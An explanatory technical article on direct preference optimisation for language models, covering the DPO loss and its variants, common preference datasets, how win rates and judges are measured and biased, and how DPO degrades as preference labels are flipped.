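# How preference optimisation copes with less data and wrong preference labels

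## What is preference optimisation, and what does it learn from?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training item, a preference pair, holds a prompt and two responses, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Comparisons are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

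### From pretraining to preferences

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text well but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

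The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. Preference training usually follows, and Lambert says it mostly teaches style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The order of the first two stages matters a good deal. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) applied DPO to Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with and without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Without it, the model learned nothing from the preference data.

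The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to improve summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries and asked people to compare pairs of summaries. They then trained a reward model, a second network that scores summaries, to give the preferred summary in each pair a higher score. Using these scores as rewards, they trained the summarising model to write summaries that scored higher. They also added a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its fine-tuned starting point. This discouraged the model from collapsing into one kind of answer, and from writing text so unlike the reward model's training data that the scores became unreliable.

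DPO has the same goal, using only a fixed set of preference pairs. It does not need a separate reward model or generate new text during training.

Preference labels can come from people, another language model, or a scoring network such as a reward model. Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a scoring network, a sentiment classifier, to compare two continuations of a film review and mark the more positive one as chosen. That task is artificial, but the experimenter knows the right label for every pair, which is rarely true of human preferences.

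### From rewards to the DPO loss

Reward models and DPO usually share one account of how a label comes about, the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Suppose each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score, its reward r(x, y). The probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

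The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. Labellers in this model sometimes pick the worse response, mostly when the two rewards are close. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

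The model simplifies human preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators differ from one another, and a single reward per response cannot represent either of these.

The DPO derivation starts from the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x. Write π_ref(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen model that is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. The goal is to choose π so as to maximise the average, over responses drawn from π, of

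r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the goal shows why π_opt maximises it. The goal becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π_opt. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_opt. The best model therefore takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to that response's reward.

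The formula is of little direct use, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both rewards, so it cancels. The preference probability then depends only on the probabilities that two language models assign to the two known responses, and these are easy to compute.

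The last step puts the trainable model π in the place of π_opt and adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one pair, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)].

The margin m is the difference between two terms, each called an implicit reward. A response's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. DPO averages the loss over the dataset.

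As an invented example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected response −40. After some training, the trained model gives them −38 and −45, so the log-ratios are +4 and −5. With β = 0.1, as in *Zephyr*, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.5, the margin is 0.9, and the loss is −log σ(0.9) = 0.34. Before training, the two models were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

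With β = 0.01, the same probabilities would give a margin of only 0.09 and a loss of 0.65. To bring the loss down to 0.34, the model would have to move ten times as far from the reference in log-probability. A smaller β therefore allows larger changes. The margin measures only relative change, so it can grow while both responses become less likely, if the rejected one's log-probability falls further.

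The size of each DPO update is proportional to σ(−m), which is large when the implicit rewards contradict the label. In the example, this weight is 0.29. If the label were reversed, the margin would be −0.9, the loss 1.24 and the weight 0.71, so the wrong label would produce an update about two and a half times as large as the correct one. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

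DPO also differs from reinforcement learning in how it penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. Reinforcement learning applies the penalty to each response the model writes during training. DPO builds the penalty into the formula for the optimal model, and Raheja and Pochhi note that it holds only at that optimum. They think this is why DPO overfits more easily.

DPO nevertheless performed well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time. Proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, achieved 57% at its best setting.

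### Four variations on the loss

Other researchers soon changed the loss, the form of the data, or both. Four of the resulting methods recur in experiments on data quality. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are now part of the subject's history. Lambert's book covers the whole DPO family in one of its seventeen chapters. The formulas below follow Raheja and Pochhi's survey.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's loss, −log σ(m), with (m − 1)², which penalises margins above 1 as well as below it. IPO was designed to stop DPO from overfitting when all the labels for a comparison agree. Limiting the margin also matters when some labels are wrong.

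Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses, each labelled good or bad, instead of pairs, so a developer can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks directly. Its loss function treats the two labels asymmetrically, based on the psychological finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model. Its reward for a response is β times the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), which removes an advantage that longer responses can otherwise gain. The loss also subtracts a fixed target γ from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards, which encourages the model to make that difference at least γ.

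Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, again without a reference model. Its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response plus a weighted term. This term compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, where an event with probability p has odds p / (1 − p).

### The datasets

Most of the preference pairs in this literature come from a few public datasets. The datasets differ in who judged the responses and how those judgements were turned into labels.

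UltraFeedback is the most widely used of these datasets. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing collections and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each prompt. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had to give a reason for each rating. It was given all four responses to a prompt together, which was meant to keep its ratings consistent. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each response with an overall score. The ratings yield 340,025 possible pairs of responses.

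Most experiments use a smaller, "binarised" version that Tunstall and colleagues made for Zephyr, with one pair per prompt. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring response, to add variety and make the task harder. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that this version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

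Picking the rejected response at random affects the score gap, which is the difference between the ratings of the two responses in a pair. If four responses have average ratings of 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 1.5, the gap between the top response and the one picked is 0.25, 1.75 or 3.25. In each case, the finished pair labels one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The score gap is a property of the dataset, while the margin depends on the model and changes during training.

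The preferred response also depends on which score is used. Tunstall and colleagues describe choosing the response with the highest mean score, but Argilla, a data-annotation company, reported that the Zephyr pairs relied on the overall score from GPT-4's critiques. Argilla found that some of those scores were clearly wrong, with responses receiving the top score of 10 alongside a scathing critique, and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. When it rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four aspect ratings, the chosen response changed in about half of them.

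Argilla then trained a model, Notus, on the new pairs, keeping the rest of the Zephyr recipe unchanged. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr 90.6%. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in Zephyr's score, which is about one point. Many of the changed pairs may have involved two good responses, so that the change had little effect, or a test on which both models win about 90% of comparisons may be unable to show which is better. Either way, two papers that both train on "binarised UltraFeedback" may be using rather different labels.

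The labels also reflect a particular standard of quality. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models, one of which had never trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with the recorded label 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer built to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance. Some labels that look wrong may therefore be right by a different standard.

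The preference labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (for "helpful and harmless") come from people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and picked between two responses at each turn. The first batch contains 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, the second contains 52,000 and 2,000, and the third contains 22,000 for helpfulness alone. In the harmlessness part, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response, so anyone training a harmless model has to treat their pick as the rejected one.

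The workers mostly followed their own sense of what was helpful. Anthropic did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

The Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset comes from the OpenAI summarisation project. Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, trained them in detail, and asked which of two summaries better conveyed a post to someone who could not read it. The summaries came from several versions of their model, simpler baselines and the people who wrote the posts. The project released 64,832 comparisons, but Cui and colleagues list 92,858 pairs for the same source, so it helps to check which count a paper uses. Another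 figure, 123,169, is the number of posts with human-written summaries, which are used for supervised fine-tuning.

Argilla's dpo-mix-7k, with about 7,000 pairs, is the smallest of the recurring datasets. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, call it small but high-quality and use it alongside UltraFeedback, which they believe contains mislabelled pairs. A result that holds on both datasets is less likely to be due to UltraFeedback's errors.

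### What the loss takes for granted

In principle, the Bradley-Terry model allows for fallible labellers. If many people judged the same pair and 73% of them picked one response, the DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of 1 in that response's favour, and training would not push the margin any higher. But a typical training file records only one judgement per pair. The loss for that pair is then −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows in the recorded direction.

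*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies what happens when some preference labels are flipped, so that they mark the worse response as chosen. In its model, every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, however much the two responses differ in quality. These flips don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which mistakes are more common when the responses are close in quality, and the standard DPO loss has no term for them.

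Preference pairs also don't record how strong a preference is. GPT-4's ratings are discarded once a pair exists, so a pair with a score gap of 0.25 counts as much in the average as one with a gap of 3.25. Standard DPO treats every recorded label as correct and every pair as equally useful. Gao and colleagues object to treating pairs equally even when the labels are right, because some pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse.

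## How is performance measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Experiments on preference data measure performance in two main ways. The first is preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs (those the model has not trained on) for which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Measuring it takes little compute, because the model only has to assign probabilities to existing text.

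Win rate tests the answers that the model itself writes. It is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to one from a named opponent, usually with ties counting as half. The judge can be a person, a language model or a reward model. Win rate comes closer to what users care about, but it depends on the prompts, the opponent and the judge.

### What preference accuracy misses

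The implicit reward measures only change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and training moves these to −47 and −41. The pair counts as correct because the chosen response rose and the rejected one fell, but the trained model still gives the rejected response a probability about 400 times (e⁶) that of the chosen one.

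Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, used a stricter measure called ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one validation set, the DPO version of Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after an adjustment for response length. They calculated that perfect training on perfect data would typically have brought both figures close to 100%.

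Much of the shortfall comes from the reference model. If its log-probability for the rejected response is c higher than for the preferred one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin reaches βc. In the example above, c is 10, so with β = 0.1 the margin must reach 1 and the loss must fall to 0.31. With c = 50, the loss must fall to 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model can score badly on it and still write good answers.

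High preference accuracy doesn't guarantee good answers either. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Each training pair had a chosen response listing a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and a rejected response listing an invalid route. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model could not write a single valid route. Training can make a correct answer a hundred times more likely, which gives it a high implicit reward, and still leave its probability close to zero.

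The same researchers found that implicit rewards depend heavily on the exact words of a response. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards performed worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrased or translated responses. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters ranked 55% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

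The mix of pairs also affects the ranking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a toy problem with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with one adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO made the best response the most likely. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each of the other two pairs, it made the best response the least likely.

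Held-out labels can be wrong too. If a fifth of them are flipped, a model that ranks every pair correctly scores only 80%.

### Why the two measures can move in opposite directions

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one good (A), one mediocre (B) and one terrible (C). The reference model writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. In the only training pair, A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. After training, the model writes A 10% of the time, B 1% and C 89%. A has become 4.5 times less likely and B 45 times, so the margin is positive. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58 and preference accuracy is 100%, but the model now usually gives the terrible answer.

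Zhang and Ranganath (2025) explain in *Preference learning made easy* that a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate, partly because the loss covers only the recorded responses and the model can shift probability to others. They also show that the mismatch remains even when the pairs come from the model's own current answers, because predicting preferences accurately is a different goal from writing preferred answers. They require a sound measure to rise with the probability that the judge prefers an answer, and to weight answers by how often the model writes them. Only win rate, or a rescaled version of it, meets both conditions. They recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

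Ranking accuracy and win rate also diverge in experiments. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B through a DPO run, measuring win rate with a GPT-4 judge on 500 prompts. Both measures rose at first, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the decline in win rate.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for preference accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B, a newer and larger model, on HH-RLHF. As DPO was allowed to move the model further from the reference, preference accuracy kept improving, while the win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. When the amount of training data was varied, preference accuracy levelled off at about half the dataset, but win rate kept rising well beyond that, so preference accuracy alone would have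 made the second half of the data look useless.

If researchers choose settings by win rate, the prompts they use for the choice no longer give an independent test. Gao and colleagues suggest using AlpacaEval 2, described below, to decide what share of a dataset to keep. They chose 50% for UltraFeedback from results on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, then tested the finished method on the same benchmark, so the score they reported is probably somewhat too high.

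### AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. All of them use a language model as the judge.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 160 (80 conversations with two turns each) |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version | None |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 |
| Score | Average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, with a correction for length | Five-point preference rating, converted to a win rate | Mark out of 10 |
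| Model pairs it can separate | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |

The last row comes from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard-Auto. The paper compared 20 leading models from April 2024 and counted two models as separated if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Those models came from several companies, whereas two variants of DPO trained from the same starting model are likely to be much closer in quality. They should therefore be harder to tell apart on all three benchmarks.

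Li and colleagues chose their prompts from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for technical accuracy. The researchers then picked 250 of the high-scoring topics at random and took two prompts from each. Most of the prompts are technical problems, so the benchmark is a poor test of casual conversation. The judge, a language model, writes its own answer to each prompt before comparing two responses. It makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, because such judges can favour a response for its position.

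By 2026, researchers often used the prompts from these benchmarks without the official opponent and judge. He and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2 with the fine-tuned starting model as the opponent and GPT-5.2 as the judge. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) used DPO models as opponents and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the main judge. In their experiments on difficult pairs, Gao and colleagues kept GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent but used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 win rates from two papers may therefore share only the 805 prompts.

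### Length bias

Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested this by adding one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, asking for either concise or detailed answers, and comparing the results with the model's standard answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed answers won 64.3%.

Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's decisions:

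P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(model term + length term + prompt term).

The model term represents how good the model is compared with the opponent. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and flattens out for large differences. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. After fitting all three, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the prompts. This estimates what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long.

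The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. The biggest falls were among open models trained on human feedback.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a model's answers are all longer, or all shorter, than the opponent's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both longer and shorter answers to separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. This matters for preference training because chosen responses are often longer than rejected ones. A model can then learn to write longer answers, and a judge whose scores aren't corrected for length will count this as an improvement.

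### How reliable are the judges?

Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that Cho and colleagues used as a judge, ranked 68% of the pairs in *RMGAP* correctly. That benchmark is deliberately varied, so the model may do better on ordinary prompts.

Random mistakes by a judge pull win rates towards 50%. If a model's answers are truly better on 80% of prompts and the judge is right 68% of the time, the expected win rate is 0.68 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.20, or about 61%. Such mistakes make real differences harder to detect but don't favour either model. Systematic mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers, are more dangerous because they can make the worse model win.

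A method's measured lead can depend on which model judges the answers. PLC-DPO, a method for correcting wrong labels during training, beat DPO 76.9% of the time on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, when a reward model judged, but 61.3% of the time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. On AlpacaEval 2, its lead over its closest rival was 2.4 points with the reward model and 0.25 points with Claude, which judged answers to a sample of 200 prompts.

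Scores are least trustworthy when one reward model both labels the training pairs and judges the result. The trained model learns to produce whatever that reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake, and the final evaluation repeats those mistakes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward model for both jobs in each experiment. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons with the models they were trained from, while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 percentage points. With Skywork-Reward-V2, win rates in one set of experiments were only 50–60%.

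UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings create a milder form of this problem, because AlpacaEval 2's official judge is closely related to GPT-4. A model trained on UltraFeedback may therefore score higher partly because it has learned to produce the kind of responses that GPT-4 models rate highly.

### Why the opponent matters

A win rate against the fine-tuned starting model shows whether preference training helped at all. A win rate against clean-label DPO, a DPO model trained on the original labels before any were flipped, shows how much damage the wrong labels did. A win rate against same-data DPO, a DPO model trained on the same pairs, errors included, shows whether a repair method is worth using on faulty data.

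A paper can truthfully report very different win rates for one model, depending on which of these comparisons it uses. Suppose that, against the starting model, a repair method trained on faulty data wins 70% of the time, clean-label DPO wins 80% and same-data DPO wins 55%. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, dividing one method's odds against the starting model by another's gives the odds that the first beats the second. The repair method's odds against the starting model are 70/30, or 2.33, and clean-label DPO's are 4, so the repair method's odds against clean-label DPO are 0.58, a win rate of 37%. The same calculation gives the repair method a 66% win rate against same-data DPO.

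A win rate against same-data DPO can also rise because the DPO model has become worse. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a public dataset called Nectar and averaged the results over three benchmarks. PLC-DPO's win rate against same-data DPO was 50.0% with the original labels and 72.3% with 30% of the labels flipped. The wrong labels probably harmed DPO more than PLC-DPO, since they are very unlikely to have improved PLC-DPO.

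Win rates from different papers may not match even when the opponent is the same kind of model. He and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the UltraChat dataset, applied DPO with UltraFeedback, and compared the result with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2's prompts. The DPO-trained model won 69% of comparisons in He and colleagues' test and about 90% in Cho and colleagues' test. The two papers used different judges and training settings, so the gap cannot be traced to one cause. It is larger than most of the differences between methods that either paper reports.

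### Sampling error and training seeds

A win rate from a limited number of prompts is an estimate. If each comparison is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true win rate of 50%, this gives:

| Prompts | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.6 points | 39% to 61% |
| 805 | 1.8 points | 46.5% to 53.5% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 47.8% to 52.2% |

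With 80 prompts, a score of 58% could easily come from two equally good models. A score of 52% needs about 2,500 prompts to be two standard errors above 50%. Ties, or judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, reduce the standard error somewhat.

He and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.6 points for AlpacaEval 2, which match the formula. Their method, Ultra-DPO, scored 78.4% and the best alternative 74.8%. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive. Because both methods answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would probably reduce this error. The paper also reports standard errors of around 0.1 points for length-controlled win rates, which are far too small to include the uncertainty from having only 805 prompts.

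Training adds variation to the scores that testing on more prompts cannot remove. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training pairs, produce different models. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds and compared each model with the one from the first seed. If the seed made no difference, every score would be close to 50%. On Vicuna, the mean was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. That mean includes the first model's comparison with itself, which should score 50%, so the other two must have averaged about 37%. On UltraFeedback's 2,000 test prompts, the same reasoning gives about 45%, four standard errors below 50%. Many papers in this field report gains smaller than this difference from a single run.

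### What a sound robustness test reports

- The flip rate, and how the experimenter chose which labels to flip.
- Win rates against the starting model, clean-label DPO and same-data DPO, on the same prompts.
- The number of prompts, with a standard error for each difference between methods.
- At least three seeds for every method, including the DPO opponents.
- Results from two unrelated judges, neither of which labelled the training pairs.
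- Average answer lengths, and a win rate that corrects for them.
- Preference accuracy on held-out pairs with unflipped labels, and a separate test of general ability.
- The prompts used to choose settings, which should not appear in the final test.

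## How often are labels wrong, and how far does DPO fall as errors increase?

Nobody knows exactly how many labels in a preference dataset are wrong, because most prompts have no answer key. Researchers instead ask a second judge to compare the same two responses and count how often it contradicts the first. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected such counts from earlier work:

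| Who or what gave the preference | Dataset | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| Language models | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Language models | TL;DR | 22% |
| Language models | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| Language models | HH-RLHF | about 30% |
| Language models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
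| Reward models | WebGPT (question answering) | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

An earlier summary puts the share of wrong labels at 20–40%, and newer figures fall in the same range. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates of 25–30% for HH-RLHF. The two general-purpose reward models in *Helpful or Safe?* contradicted 25–27% of the UltraFeedback labels they re-scored.

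### Why disagreement is not the same as error

If the recorded labels are wrong with probability a, the second judge is wrong with probability b, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) of the pairs. A disagreement rate of 25% could mean that the labels are perfect and the judge is wrong a quarter of the time, that the judge is perfect and a quarter of the labels are wrong, or that each is wrong about 15% of the time. If the labels and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, some errors will not show up as disagreement.

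Labellers sometimes disagree without either making a clear error. If two labellers with identical tastes each pick the better response 73% of the time, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, they will disagree on 39% of such pairs.

An experiment on data cleaning shows how much the distinction matters. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, used second judges to find suspicious labels in four datasets, then either flipped those labels or removed the pairs. One judge was GPT-4o, and another was a committee of six public reward models that decided by majority. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each version of the data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores:

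| Treatment of disputed pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Flip if GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip if most reward models disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if most reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

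Flipping the disputed labels lowered the score in seven of the eight cases, and removing the disputed pairs raised it in seven of eight. Flipping corrects the wrong labels but also makes the correct ones wrong, so it reduces errors only when more than half of the disputed labels are wrong. The results suggest that the share was often lower. Removal can help even then, because disputed pairs probably include more errors than the rest, as well as close calls from which the model learns little.

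Factors other than the error rate also matter. When Yeh and Li removed only the pairs whose labels all six reward models contradicted, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, fell to 3.27, even though those labels should have been the most suspect. The reward models may have scored responses by a different standard from the one used by the people who labelled for safety.

A figure such as "25% noise" is therefore best read as a disagreement rate. The true error rate could be well below 25%, but it could also be higher if both judges share the same flaws.

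### How one flipped label outweighs several correct ones

Researchers usually measure the damage from label errors by flipping a known share of a dataset's labels at random. DPO's loss gives these flipped labels a large influence.

As explained earlier, the size of a pair's update is proportional to σ(−m). Suppose the model correctly favours one response by a margin of 2. If the label is correct, the pair has a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. If the label is flipped, the margin in the label's direction is −2 and the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large. In general the ratio is e^m, so it grows as the model gets better at telling good responses from bad. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this weighting "aggressive" and warn that it can amplify the effect of wrong labels.

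Imagine many similar pairs, a share ε of them flipped, and a model that cannot tell which ones. The upward and downward pulls balance when

(1 − ε) σ(−m) = ε σ(m), which gives m = log [(1 − ε) / ε].

Correct and flipped labels balance at a margin of 2.2 when 10% of labels are flipped, 1.4 at 20%, 0.85 at 30% and 0.41 at 40%. The margin keeps the right sign until half the labels are wrong.

Liang and colleagues prove a more general version. If labellers prefer one response to the other with probability P, and a fraction ε of labels is then flipped at random, the best DPO model trained on unlimited data gives that preference a probability of P + (1 − 2P)ε. A preference of 90% becomes 74% when 20% of labels are flipped. Flipping multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the ranking never reverses while ε is below one half.

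On this account, random flips should weaken the preferences DPO learns without teaching it false ones. But in real training data each pair has a single label, and a model with billions of parameters can memorise a wrong one, with no correctly labelled copies of the pair to counteract it. Liang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on TL;DR data with some labels flipped. The losses on flipped and correct pairs were similar, and the gap between them narrowed during training.

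### A controlled test from 2024

To measure how quickly performance falls as label errors increase, Gao, Alon and Metzler needed data with known true labels. They trained T5-XXL, Google's 11-billion-parameter model, on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then used DPO to train T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and was small even for 2024. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts from TL;DR and continuing conversations from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

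For each prompt, T5-Large wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. The larger model's scores gave the true label for each pair, and the researchers introduced errors in one of three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks a response with probability σ(score difference / temperature), so most mistakes fall on close pairs, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A higher temperature produces more mistakes.
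- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each score before comparing them, which imitates an imperfect reward model.

They adjusted the settings so that all three methods produced the same share of wrong labels, which they raised in steps from 5% to 50%. They trained with β = 0.5, then used T5-XXL's scores to compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. They repeated each experiment five to ten times with different seeds.

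Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the starting model on more than half of the prompts, but with completely random labels it did worse. The three kinds of noise were about equally harmful at the same noise rate.

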